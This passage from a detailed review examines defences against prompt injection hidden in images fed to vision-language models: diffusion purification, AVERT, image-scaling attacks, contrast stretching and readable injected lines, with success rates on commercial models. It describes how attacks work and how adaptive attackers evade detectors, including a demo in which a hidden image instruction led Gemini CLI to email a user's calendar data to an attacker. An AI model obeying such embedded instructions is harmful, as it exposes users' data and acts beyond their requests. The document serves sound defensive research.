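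To support the idea, Fu and colleagues adapt the proof behind randomized smoothing. Suppose that, when someone adds noise to the clean picture, the encoder picks the right label with probability at least p₁ and any other with probability at most p₂. The noisy attacked image will then most often get the right label too if

(1 − α)/α ≥ ( 2‖δ‖₂ / (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)) )²

This is the formula for the certified radius, solved for the noise instead of the perturbation. It is of little use at ordinary perturbation budgets. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an l2 norm of about 12.2. With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the formula then requires noise with a standard deviation about 9.5 times the whole range from black to white. No encoder could recognise a picture through that much noise, so p₁ would not be 0.9. The evidence that DiffCAP works at realistic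 noise levels therefore has to come from experiments. Fu and colleagues report that it beat other defences at captioning and question answering on three VLMs, and was competitive at classification.

The defender sets the threshold τ by adding noise to pairs of clean and attacked images until their similarity scores look alike, then taking the average score of the clean images at that point. The threshold therefore depends on having representative attacks. An attacker who knows the rule could also look for a perturbation that barely moves the embedding during the first steps, so that DiffCAP stops early and leaves much of the perturbation in place.

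A diffusion model can also help detect attacks. CIDER (2024) compares how closely an image matches the user's text before and after denoising, and treats a large change as a sign of attack. A readable instruction that survives denoising would cause little change.

### DiffPure against hidden instructions

The AVERT experiments by Nguyen and colleagues provide the most direct test of DiffPure against injected instructions. They cover advertisements, malicious links, forced text and unrequested tool calls on four VLMs. DiffPure stopped every attack, but the attackers had not planned for it. It also reduced performance much more on some benchmarks than on others. The table shows benchmark scores for Qwen2-VL on clean images.

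| Benchmark | Undefended | DiffPure | AVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (documents) | 93.3 | 14.0 | 92.6 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 83.6 | 18.4 | 83.0 |
| VisualWebBench (web pages) | 60.7 | 17.8 | 59.7 |
| TextVQA (text in scenes) | 84.0 | 40.5 | 82.6 |
| OCRBench (reading text) | 83.4 | 45.8 | 81.4 |
| MM-Vet (open questions) | 62.4 | 46.3 | 59.5 |
| MMBench (general) | 85.1 | 82.7 | 85.1 |
| CountBench (counting) | 82.5 | 81.3 | 82.5 |

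DiffPure would hardly affect a vision-language model's count of the horses in a field, but it would usually make the model misread the total on an invoice. The strokes of small print are about as fine as the detail that the noise it adds is meant to destroy, and the diffusion model replaces them with shapes that only resemble print.

LLaVA kept at least 20 percentage points more of its normal performance under DiffPure than the other three VLMs did. But the LLaVA version in the test scored only 3.0 on DocVQA without any defence, so it had almost no reading ability to lose. The other three are a better guide to how DiffPure would affect a current VLM.

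### Removing unusual features inside the model

AVERT edits the values that the language model reads from the image tokens and leaves the image itself unchanged. Like ECSO, it intervenes only after checking the VLM's answer. ECSO's check for harm missed most of the injections in these experiments. ECSO left average attack success between 73% and 90%, and did not reduce the success of injected tool calls.

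AVERT looks for an answer that depends on unusual features of the image. Beforehand, the defender records typical statistics for every attention head (one of the many parallel units that carry out attention) from 273 clean images. For a new image, AVERT searches each head for the directions u that are unusually active, measured by

λ(u) = uᵀ C(x) u / uᵀ B u

where C(x) describes how strongly this image excites each direction and B describes the same for clean images. If a direction has an energy of 12 for the new image and 2 for typical ones, λ is 6. AVERT collects the directions with the highest ratios, together with the one along which the average has shifted most. On Qwen2-VL it takes 16 of each head's 128 dimensions.

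Clean images have unusual features too, so removing them every time would damage good answers. AVERT first applies two tests to the answer that the VLM has already written:

1. It removes the unusual directions and recalculates how likely each token of the answer is. The score is the average fall in log-probability over the three tokens that fall most.
2. It keeps the directions but replaces the user's question with three unrelated ones, such as "What is 17 plus 25?" The score is the average change in log-probability over the first four tokens.

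If either score reaches its threshold, the VLM answers again with the unusual directions removed. Otherwise the user gets the original answer.

In one example, an attacked street scene made Qwen2-VL write that two zebras were standing in the woods. After the repair, its answer described a street. Removing the directions lowered the log-probability of the three most affected tokens by an average of 5.91, making them about 370 times less likely. This passed the threshold of 3.59, or about 36 times. The second score was −1.79, meaning the opening tokens were still about a sixth as likely after an irrelevant question, which also passed the threshold of −1.98.

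Without a defence, attacks succeeded 86% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the VLM. AVERT reduced this to between 0.1% and 0.6% and kept 96.2% to 98.5% of normal performance. On the newer Qwen3-VL, tested with one family of attacks, AVERT reduced the success rate from 95.2% to 1.7%.

The tests flagged 5.2% of clean answers in the development data, and they flagged long answers more often than short ones. After a false alarm, the user only gets a somewhat worse answer. Setting the thresholds to flag fewer clean answers lets more attacks through. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed the tests to flag only 0.25% of clean answers, AVERT stopped 79% of attacks in one experiment.

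AVERT took 4.3 seconds per input on average, compared with 2.0 without a defence and 13.7 with DiffPure. However, a language model judged that 76% of the answers to attacked images still dealt properly with the user's question under DiffPure, compared with 64% under AVERT. Most of the gap came from questions about objects that were not in the picture. When asked about a dog's breed in a photograph without a dog, the VLM defended by AVERT named a dachshund, while the one defended by DiffPure said that there was no dog. AVERT had removed the forced text but left other effects of the perturbation.

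### Attackers who know about AVERT

Nguyen and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on Qwen2-VL with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They used 12 images that had to work for many questions and 48 that each targeted a single question. The table compares the attacks' success with and without AVERT.

| Strategy | Questions | Success without AVERT | Success with AVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive removal | Many | 84.4% | 25.8% |
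| Survive removal | One | 75.0% | 22.9% |
| Survive removal and pass the tests | Many | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Survive removal and pass the tests | One | 16.7% | 14.6% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that an attack strong enough to work can be detected. The last row supports this only in part. Its percentages correspond to 8 and 7 of the 48 images, so nearly every attack that worked also got past AVERT. The difficulty was finding such images, and a better search might find more. The attack also recalculated the unusual directions only once every ten updates of the image, so it used slightly outdated ones in between. Errors of that sort had made DiffPure look strong.

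They did not run a matching test on DiffPure, so its 0% and AVERT's 25.8% are not comparable. Evidence from classifiers suggests that an attacker who planned for DiffPure could do much better against it, although forcing a model to produce a whole sentence is harder than changing a classifier's label.

Developers who use a commercial VLM through its public interface can't install AVERT, because it needs access to the model's internal values. They could run DiffPure, but the model would lose its ability to read documents. These experiments tested both defences only against computed perturbations, not readable instructions. The TextVQA scores suggest that an injected instruction in lettering the size of a shop sign would often remain legible after DiffPure, since Qwen2-VL still scored 40.5 on questions about text in ordinary scenes when given redrawn images.

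## Resizing and contrast changes that make hidden text visible

Shrinking an image or raising its contrast can turn an invisible instruction into readable text, whereas defenders use DiffPure and most other transformations to remove hidden content. An attacker can exploit this when an AI product shrinks the image just before the model receives it, but a defender can make the same change first and check the result.

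### How shrinking can produce a different picture

Suppose software shrinks an image from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224, so that each new pixel replaces a 4 by 4 block of old ones. The simplest method, nearest neighbour, copies one pixel from each block and ignores the other 15. An attacker who changes only the copied pixels, 6.25% of the image, can put almost any picture into the small version, while a person looking at the large one mostly sees the unchanged pixels.

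Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, give a general limit on the share r of pixels that affect the result:

r ≤ (σₕ · σᵥ) / (βₕ · βᵥ)

β is the shrink factor, σ is the width of the window of pixels that the method combines into each new pixel, and h and v stand for horizontal and vertical. In the software libraries OpenCV and TensorFlow, the window is 1 pixel wide for nearest-neighbour scaling, 2 for bilinear and 4 for bicubic.

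| Shrink factor | Nearest neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.25% | 25% | 100% |
| 8 | 1.6% | 6.25% | 25% |
| 10 | 1% | 4% | 16% |

The attacker can lower the share of pixels that scaling uses by uploading a larger image. The share can also be lower than the formula gives. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, note that OpenCV and TensorFlow in effect use nearest neighbour whenever the scaling factor is an odd whole number. At a factor of 5, bilinear scaling then uses 4% of the pixels instead of 16%.

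Engineers call this effect aliasing. The usual remedy, anti-aliasing, widens the window as the shrink factor grows, so that every original pixel contributes to the result. Pillow, another common library, does this for all its resizing methods except nearest neighbour.

### From image labels to Google's Gemini

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced the image-scaling attack in *Seeing is Not Believing*. They altered 935 photographs of other subjects so that each became a picture of a sheep when shrunk, then sent them to four commercial image-recognition services. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every one as a sheep or a goat. Microsoft Azure tagged more than 60% of them as sheep with a confidence above 0.9.

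The services did not disclose their scaling methods or the size they shrank images to. Xiao and colleagues could work out both in a few minutes with 150 test images, because there were only 600 likely combinations. Keeping these settings secret therefore gives a provider little protection. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed the problem and began fixing it, while Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions with the researchers.

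In a 2020 press release from TU Braunschweig, Konrad Rieck, who worked on both of the later studies, said that nobody had yet reported a real attack. The risk to classifiers was also limited, since a wrong label rarely does much harm by itself. An attacker can gain much more from a model that follows written instructions and can use software tools.

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes how the security company used scaling to hide instructions for such models. The attack worked on these products:

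- Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool
- Gemini's website, and its programming interface when used through a command-line program
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's console for developers
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

In the Gemini CLI demonstration, the user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, and the model emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The researchers had connected Gemini CLI to Zapier, a service that lets a model operate other applications. Zapier's default configuration approved every tool call without asking the user.

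Trail of Bits showed that the attack worked on these products in August 2025, but it gives no success rates and reports no response from Google or Genspark. The company released Anamorpher, its tool for making such images, as open-source software, which also lets developers test their own systems. A later talk at Black Hat Europe, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), extended the work to audio processing and to dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.

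Developers still have not solved the problem. Reddy (2026) has announced a live demonstration of the attack at a security conference in November 2026. He writes in the abstract that turning on anti-aliasing stops the attack, but that a lot of image code leaves anti-aliasing off by default.

### Scaling methods that use every pixel

For example, 15 pixels in a block of 16 have the value 100, and the attacker has set the other, which nearest-neighbour resizing copies, to 200.

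| Method | New pixel |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 200 |
| Average of the block | 106.25 |
| Median of the other 15 pixels | 100 |

Area scaling averages the pixels in each block. To raise that average from 100 to 200, the attacker would have to add a total of 1,600 across the block's 16 pixels. No pixel can go above 255, so at least 11 of them would have to change, and a person would probably notice.

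Quiring and colleagues designed two attacks for area scaling. In every case, both produced the attacker's picture in the small version but also left parts of it visible in the large one. One attack typically changed a pixel by roughly 95 of the 255 levels and the other by roughly 118, compared with 14 or less in the best attacks on vulnerable scaling methods. Choosing the most suitable starting photograph for each hidden picture made the changes smaller, but the hidden picture was still visible.

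Thirty-six people also reported what they could see in attacked images. At shrink factors above 5, they missed the hidden picture in most images made for OpenCV and TensorFlow. They always noticed it in images made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods.

For developers who have to keep a vulnerable scaling method, Quiring and colleagues propose a median filter. It replaces each pixel that the method will use with the median of its neighbours, leaving out any neighbours that the method will also use. The filter restored the original label on at least 99.6% of attacked images and preserved it on about 99% of clean ones. Attackers who planned for the filter began to succeed only when they could change about 40% of the pixels in each neighbourhood, and changing 20% already left obvious traces.

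These are unusually good results against attackers who know the defence. Quiring and colleagues attribute them to the simple structure of scaling, which a defender can analyse completely, unlike that of a large neural network.

Trail of Bits nevertheless advises against relying on a less vulnerable scaling method, because attacks are not limited to the three methods its tool covers. It does not report testing an attack on area scaling. Because area scaling takes a plain average, any words in the small image must also be in the large one, as differences in average brightness. Area scaling therefore doesn't remove every hidden instruction, but the attacker has to use text that is at least faintly present at full size.

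It also offers little protection against adversarial perturbations. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) designed a black-box attack that targets the scaling step, the scaling defence and the classifier together, and found that most scaling defences did not stop it. Such an attack only has to change the classifier's label, and it can do this without making the downscaled image look like a different picture.

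### Showing people what the model receives

Trail of Bits would prefer that products limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. Xiao and colleagues considered a stricter version, which accepts only images that already match the model's input size, but rejected it as impractical for many internet services because users upload pictures of all sizes.

If a product shrinks images, Trail of Bits recommends showing the user the exact picture the model receives, even in command-line tools and programming interfaces. Vertex AI Studio showed the large original, so users could not see the hidden instruction.

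The preview should appear at its actual size, with one screen pixel per image pixel. Xiao and colleagues found that web browsers could also turn one picture into another when a page displayed it at a different size, so a resized preview might differ from the model's input. Previews are also of little use when an agent opens images with nobody watching. Reddy recommends logging the processed pixels, not just the uploaded file, which would at least let an investigator see what the model received.

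Trail of Bits thinks the strongest defence is to design the system so that text in an image cannot trigger a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation. In the calendar demonstration, this would have let the user refuse the email even without seeing the hidden text.

### Detecting the attack by comparing two versions

An ordinary photograph looks much the same after software shrinks it and enlarges it again, apart from some lost detail. An image made for a scaling attack turns into the hidden picture instead. Xiao and colleagues compared the distribution of brightness before and after shrinking. The similarity was 0.96 for one photograph of a sheep and 0.50 for a version that became a wolf when shrunk.

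Quiring, Müller and Rieck tested this idea and several others on equal numbers of attacked and clean images. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of clean images in the training data. Some of the detectors compare the image with a copy that has been shrunk and then enlarged, or with a median-filtered copy. Others check for regular patterns, because the attacker has to change pixels at fixed intervals.

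The attack either replaced the whole small picture or added a black box of 225 pixels to it. The last column of the table shows the share of those boxes detected, which follows from the accuracy and the false alarm rate.

| Detector | Accuracy, whole picture | Accuracy, small box | Boxes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of regular patterns | 99.9% | 89.8% | 81% |
| Position of regular patterns | 100% | 81.0% | 63% |
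| Comparison with filtered copy | 99.8% | 50.2% | 1% |
| Same, patch by patch | 96.5% | 76.4% | 54% |
| Comparison with shrunken and enlarged copy | 98.5% | 49.7% | 0% |

The detector, which compares pixels patch by patch, found only about half of the boxes. The researchers write that this method detects at least three out of four small changes, but their 76.4% figure also counts correct decisions on clean images.

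An older detector, from *Decamouflage* (Kim, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2020), counts frequency peaks anywhere in an image and was right only 50% of the time. The newer detectors do better partly because they calculate where an attack's peaks should be, so they can ignore peaks elsewhere from harmless patterns such as a radiator grille.

A hidden instruction probably falls between these two tests in how much of the picture it changes. The box covers 0.45% of a 224 by 224 pixel picture, while forty letters of 8 by 12 pixels each would cover nearly 8%. An attacker might also change the background behind the letters.

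Comparing an image with a copy that has been shrunk and then enlarged raises far fewer false alarms than JailGuard. In the whole-picture test, it flagged about 0.5% of clean images. With 100 attacks among 100,000 images, it would detect about 98 of the attacks and raise about 490 false alarms, compared with JailGuard's 20,650. It also doesn't need to run the VLM.

An attacker who knows about the detectors can hide the regular patterns. Quiring, Müller and Rieck weakened the frequencies that one detector measures, which reduced its accuracy on whole-picture attacks from 99.9% to 63%. Of the attacked images, 84% still produced the attacker's intended label. Adding false peaks reduced the other detector's accuracy to between 50% and 62%, and nearly all of those attacks still worked. The images lost some brightness and contrast.

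The researchers argue that an attacker can't evade the comparison with an enlarged copy in the same way, because enlarging uses every pixel of the small picture and preserves whatever appeared in it. They checked this against the code of three libraries but did not run an attack. The comparison doesn't work for small changes, even when the attacker doesn't try to evade it. They recommend using both kinds of detector together with a safer scaling method.

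### Faint letters and contrast stretching

Zhu's low-contrast text is present at full size, in a shade close to the background, so it does not depend on shrinking. A single copy of the instruction is often enough. At a budget of 8/255, one copy made the model name the attacker's breed on 26.6% of images, compared with 37.6% for eight copies. At 16/255 and 32/255, one copy succeeded on 48.6% and 69.4% of images. Eight copies did no better than four at those two budgets, perhaps because the copies interfered with each other.

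Faint text can also reach a model through screenshots. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, was vulnerable to instructions hidden this way. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, they warn that if a user is logged in to a bank or email account, just asking an AI browser to summarise a Reddit post could let an attacker steal money or private data.

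Contrast stretching makes such text easier to see. It spreads the values in an area over the whole range from black to white:

v′ = 255 · (v − a) / (b − a)

where v is the old value, v′ is the new one, and a and b are the lowest and highest values in the area. Suppose part of a sky has values from 200 to 204, and an attacker raises the pixels inside the letters by 8, to between 208 and 212. After stretching, the sky runs from 0 to 85 and the letters from 170 to 255, so they stand out clearly.

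The software has to stretch small areas separately, because stretching a whole photograph that already contains black and white (a = 0, b = 255) changes nothing. Stretching also does little in areas with a lot of texture. In grass with values from 80 to 160, the same letters would differ from their surroundings by only about 23 levels after stretching, while the grass would vary by more than 230. But Zhu's algorithm puts its letters in the most evenly coloured areas, where stretching works best. An attacker could move the letters into the grass, though they would probably be harder for the VLM to read there too.

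A defender could run text-recognition software on both the original and the contrast-stretched copy and look for words that appear only in the second. Some of these words would be harmless, such as watermarks, pale hints in web forms, or print showing through from the back of a scanned page, so the defender would also need to check whether they read like an instruction. Zhu did not test contrast stretching, and he wrote that no defence designed specifically for his attack existed, so the check's detection and false alarm rates are unknown.

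The stretched copy should go to the text-recognition software or the user, but not to the VLM, because stretching makes the hidden instruction easier to follow. Some ordinary transformations can also make hidden text clearer. Reducing each colour channel to 8 levels, as Guo and colleagues did, puts the levels about 36 apart. If letters differ from an evenly coloured background by 8 in one channel, there is about a 22% chance that a rounding boundary falls between the two values, which increases the difference to about 36. Otherwise, the letters disappear from that channel. If the three channels are independent, the chance that the letters become stronger in at least one is 1 − 0.78³, or about 53%.

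### Words that appear only from a distance

Some optical illusions hide words in the broad pattern of light and dark across a picture. A person can often read them by stepping back or squinting. *SemVink* (2025) tested eleven VLMs on pictures with hidden words or objects, and the models recognised between 0% and 5.36% of the hidden content. Hints and worked examples made little difference. Shrinking the picture helped in some cases, within a certain range of sizes. Imitating squinting did not help the models in a test on a picture containing the words "New York".

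The difference may come from how an image encoder divides up a picture. If its patches are 14 pixels square, a letter 280 pixels tall spans 20 patches, each filled with details of the scene. When the picture is shrunk to a tenth of its size, the letter spans two patches and most of the detail is lost. Blurring the picture, as squinting does, would also remove detail, but the letter would still span 20 patches.

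Area scaling doesn't protect against this, because it preserves the averages that contain the words. Such a picture is of little use to an attacker if the model receives it at a size where it can't read the words. But a defence that gives the model smaller copies, as JailGuard's crop-and-resize edit can, might make the instruction readable. A defender could instead check copies at several sizes with separate text-recognition software. That software would have to handle very small images, which *SemVink* reports were difficult for smaller VLMs such as LLaVA-7B.

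## Readable injected text: tests on commercial models in 2026

An attacker can get an instruction past a user without faint letters or a resizing trick, because someone who wants one figure from a scanned form may never read the line at the top of the page. *Repeat-After-Me* tests several simple defences against such readable instructions on commercial VLMs.

### One added line

The researchers took 100 document images, each with an ordinary question about its contents, and added a single line of text at the top of each image without changing the question. The model had a software tool, with an instruction to use it only if the user's request explicitly required it. The attack succeeded only if the model called the tool in the correct format, with every argument exactly as the attacker had specified. Merely describing the call, or getting one digit of an account number wrong, counted as a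 failure.

The researchers tailored the line to each model by watching its answers, so they needed only black-box access. With no defence, the attack succeeded on 47% of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 47% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 85% with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a second test, the attacker only had to extract a piece of private information from the model's instructions, and the rates rose to between 90% and 99%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, that the study does not cover.

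Under the same conditions, two methods that computed adversarial perturbations on other models never succeeded against any of the three commercial models. Readable text is therefore more practical for an attacker without access to the weights, at least when the goal is something as exact as a tool call.

### What seven simple defences achieved

The researchers then tested seven defences on the successful images. Two add an instruction to the model's system prompt, two alter the image, and three have a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, extract the text from the image. The table shows the share of the 100 tasks on which the attack succeeded.

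| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Instruction to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Instruction to use tools only when the user asks | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| JPEG compression at low quality | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution, then restoring the size | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Extracted text, with suspected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
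| The same, with a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| All extracted text, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

No defence brought the attack success rate close to zero on all three models. Marking the extracted text as untrusted was the most consistent, but halving the resolution worked much better on GPT-5.5 and much worse on Gemini. Small differences in the table could be due to chance, because a rate near 50% from 100 tasks has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

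In all three text-extraction defences, the main model still receives the original image. Removing the injected line from the extracted text therefore doesn't hide it from the model, which probably explains why that defence did little without the added warning. The last defence keeps the injected line in the extracted text and puts a sentence before and after the whole text telling the model not to follow instructions inside it. The model therefore receives the attacker's words twice, once in the image and once in the text between those sentences.

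JPEG compression removed most of the effect of some whole-image perturbations, but 45% to 76% of the successful readable-text attacks survived it, depending on the model. Even that reduction may overstate how much the compression itself protects, because a line tailored to one task is somewhat fragile to any change. When the researchers moved a successful line to a different document with a different question, and used no defence, the attack rate fell from 47% to 30% on GPT-5.5 and from 85% to 56% on Gemini, where the move stopped more attacks than JPEG did.

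The strict definition of success may also make the two image edits look more effective than they are. If blurring makes the model misread one character of an argument, the attack counts as stopped, even though the model followed the attacker's instruction and tried to make the call.

### Size, contrast and position

The researchers also varied the appearance of the injected text with no defence in place. By default, the text ran across the top of the page in high-contrast letters sized to fit on one line.

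| Injected line | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Letters of 8 pixels | 5% | 7% | 76% |
| Letters of 12 pixels | 34% | 12% | 71% |
| Letters of 16 pixels | 43% | 24% | 82% |
| Letters of 24 pixels | 39% | 32% | 70% |
| Medium contrast | 30% | 26% | 82% |
| Low contrast | 13% | 0% | 82% |
| Almost the colour of the page | 0% | 0% | 77% |
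| Centre of the page | 0% | 18% | 63% |
| Right-hand side | 6% | 7% | 45% |

These figures explain much of GPT-5.5's result. Halving the resolution leaves a 16-pixel letter with about as much detail as an 8-pixel one, and GPT-5.5 followed 43% of the injected lines at 16 pixels but 5% at 8. The 5% is close to the 4% in the defence test, though the comparison is rough because the default letters varied in size.

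Gemini followed the line at almost any size or contrast, so it makes sense that blurring it helped less. The 77% success rate of attacks on Gemini using text that nearly matches the page is also the most worrying figure for users, who could easily overlook such a line. Claude Opus 4.7 fits the pattern less well, because small letters sharply reduced the attack success rate, yet about half of the successful attacks still worked at half the resolution.

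Position also mattered. GPT-5.5 never followed the injected line when it was in the centre of the page, although that position does not make the letters smaller or paler. The line may have overlapped the document's own text, or the model may give more weight to a heading than to words in the middle of a page.

### Failing to read and refusing to obey

An attack can fail because the model cannot read the text, or because it reads the text but does not follow it. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) turned 1,000 harmful requests into images of black text on white and measured how often these attacks succeeded. They told four models to follow the instructions in the image, so the models did not have to choose between the text and a question from the user.

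The attack success rate with letters 6 pixels high ranged from 0.3% on GPT-4o to 24% on Qwen3-VL-4B. The rate rose quickly as letter height increased to 10 or 12 pixels, then levelled off. Moderate blur lowered it by at most about 5 percentage points. Heavy blur cut it from 18% to 0.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 74.5% to 26.7% on Mistral-Large-3.

Tilting the text by 30 degrees halved the success rate on Mistral. The researchers describe Claude as less affected, but its rate also fell by more than half, from 18% to 8.3%. Rotation therefore seems to work better than mild blur against plain text. This fits JailGuard's results for text on blank images, where it had its lowest detection rate.

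A follow-up by Cisco, where the three researchers work, separates failures to read the text from refusals. It uses 50 requests that succeeded as ordinary text on both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but failed on both as degraded images. With 6-pixel letters, GPT-4o failed to read the text in 35 of the 50 cases and refused in 10. The researchers then added a small perturbation that made the text easier for models to read. Reading failures fell to 10, but refusals rose to 28, and only one attack succeeded.

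Claude behaved differently when the images were heavily blurred. Before the perturbation, it gave an empty answer to 39 of the 50 images. After the perturbation, this fell to 14, and the attack succeeded on 28% of the images. The blur had been blocking some requests that Claude would not have refused.

The same distinction helps explain the results for the newer models. GPT-5.5 mostly failed to follow its system prompt's instructions about how to treat images, so an edit that made the injected line hard to read helped it most. Gemini 3.1 Pro could apparently read the line in nearly any form, so instructions on how to treat the line helped it most. This is an inference, because *Repeat-After-Me* does not report asking the models to copy out the line. Refusals may also help less against injections than they did in Cisco's test, because an unrequested payment looks like any other payment, whereas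 a request for harmful content gives a model an obvious reason to refuse.

### Turning the picture back into text

Later results confirm that models often read an injected command without following it. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six smaller models 191 documents, as text or as page images. Each document contained a command to add a marker to the answer, change its format or replace it with a fixed phrase. The system prompt told the models to treat the document as untrusted.

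When asked, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite correctly copied out the command to add a marker from 91% of the page images tested, but it obeyed the command on only 38%. GPT-5-nano copied it out from 52% and obeyed it on none. Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 obeyed no commands of any type on page images, and at most about 5% in text. Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed the command to add a marker on only 5% of page images, but it obeyed the command to replace its whole answer on 78%.

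For anyone thinking of extracting the text from an image, the most important result concerns Qwen. Liu and colleagues compared three versions of the same 89 documents:

| What Qwen3-VL-8B received | Commands followed |
|---|---|
| Original text | 71% |
| Text extracted from the page image | 42% |
| Page image | 1% |

Text extraction thus removed most of the protection that the image format had provided, even though it introduced recognition errors. Correcting the errors in the command made Qwen reproduce the attacker's exact wording more often, but hardly changed how often it followed the command. The general warning in the system prompt did not prevent this. The label in *Repeat-After-Me* worked much better, perhaps because it stood directly before and after the extracted text, or because the models tested there were far more capable. Extracting text without a label that works on the model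 in use could make injections more effective.

The low rates for page images also depend on the attacker having only one try. Liu and colleagues prepared alternative wordings and counted an attack as successful if any of the first few worked. With one wording, Qwen added the marker 37 percentage points less often for images than for text, and the gap shrank to 3 points with eight wordings. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite showed a similar pattern, but GPT-5-nano remained much harder to attack through images.

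### Why a strong enough edit also erases the user's text

An image edit treats all the text on a page alike, so it can remove an injected line and keep the rest only if they differ in something the edit acts on, such as size or contrast. The attacker chooses the injected line's size and contrast. Suppose an invoice has 12-pixel print and the attacker writes in 24-pixel letters. Halving the resolution leaves the invoice with the detail of 6-pixel print and the injected line with the detail of 12-pixel print, so the invoice total becomes harder to read than the attacker's instructions. GPT-5.5 still followed injected lines 34% of the time at 12 pixels.

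Image transformation works better when the attacker makes the injected text smaller or paler than the text the user needs, to keep it inconspicuous. Even then, the transformation may also remove footnotes, serial numbers and faded stamps.

*Repeat-After-Me* does not report how any of the seven defences affected the models' answers to the users' questions, so the 4% on GPT-5.5 may have come with considerably worse answers. The 100 documents came from DocVQA, the benchmark on which Qwen2-VL lost most of its score under DiffPure. Nguyen and colleagues found similar falls on two other models, from 94.5 to 12.1 on Qwen2.5-VL and from 87.2 to 11.9 on InternVL2.5. A milder loss of detail lowers scores less. At the coarsest page resolution and letter size that Liu and colleagues tried, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 42.2 on harmless questions, compared with 48.7 at their usual settings.

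A defender could avoid this trade-off by finding the injected line and painting over it, leaving the rest of the page intact. The line has to be covered before the image encoder runs. When Liu and colleagues stopped Qwen from using the image tokens at the position of the injected command, it still added the marker correctly 47% of the time, compared with 53% before, because the encoder had already spread the command to tokens elsewhere on the page. When they blocked the tokens of a command in ordinary text, success fell from 91% to zero.

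### Attackers who adapt, and a comparison nobody ran

*Repeat-After-Me* used images tailored to undefended models and did not revise them for any of the seven defences, so an attacker who planned for a defence would probably do better. An attacker facing the halved resolution could start by using larger letters, and one facing a label or a warning could look for wording that works despite it.

Another of their experiments comes closer to an adaptive test. They attacked a simulation of OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can connect to chat channels, whose built-in prompts warn the model not to follow instructions in outside content. The researchers tailored the image with those warnings in place and also sent a text message. The attack succeeded on 90% of the tasks with GPT-5.5 and 100% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0% and 32% for text alone. Defences for text have fared no better. In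 *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 such defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

*Repeat-After-Me* also does not test a detector that compares the model's responses to several copies of an image. Tool calls would suit such a detector, because software can check whether two calls match exactly and does not have to judge whether two paragraphs mean the same. The defence table allows a rough estimate. If every attack that survived an edit had also worked on the original image, the share of successful attacks for which the original and the edited copy would disagree is:

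| Edited copy | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 55% | 49% | 24% |
| Halved resolution | 91% | 47% | 33% |

A detector of this kind would catch most of these attacks on GPT-5.5 but miss about two thirds of those on Gemini. The estimate does not measure false alarms. In these tasks the user never wanted a tool call, so any call was suspicious. If a user asked the model to pay an invoice, the model might misread the account number in the blurred copy, and the two calls would differ even without an attack.

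Separate text-recognition software could look for injected commands instead, but it may not read the same words as the VLM. Cisco warns that an attacker could alter degraded text so that a VLM can read it but people and text-recognition filters cannot, though its post reports no test with such a filter.

### What developers report about newer models

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 for resistance to prompt injection, according to the model's July 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in which the model operated a web browser. It also reports that in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

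Other developers publish fewer injection results. According to a comparison by VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covers only injections that arrive through connectors, which link the model to outside services, and the tests use known attacks. Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

These figures group attacks by the agent's task and do not show how often instructions in images worked. The closest figures are for agents that use a graphical interface, which usually work from screenshots. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time in this setting without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. The same model resisted every attack in a coding environment.

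The newest results are hard to compare with the 47% for Claude Opus 4.7 because the tests allowed very different numbers of attempts. *Repeat-After-Me* allowed up to 1,600 queries per task, about a hundred times the 15 attempts used to measure Opus 5's 2.0%. Opus 5 may well be much harder to attack through images, but showing that would require a test with a similar number of attempts.
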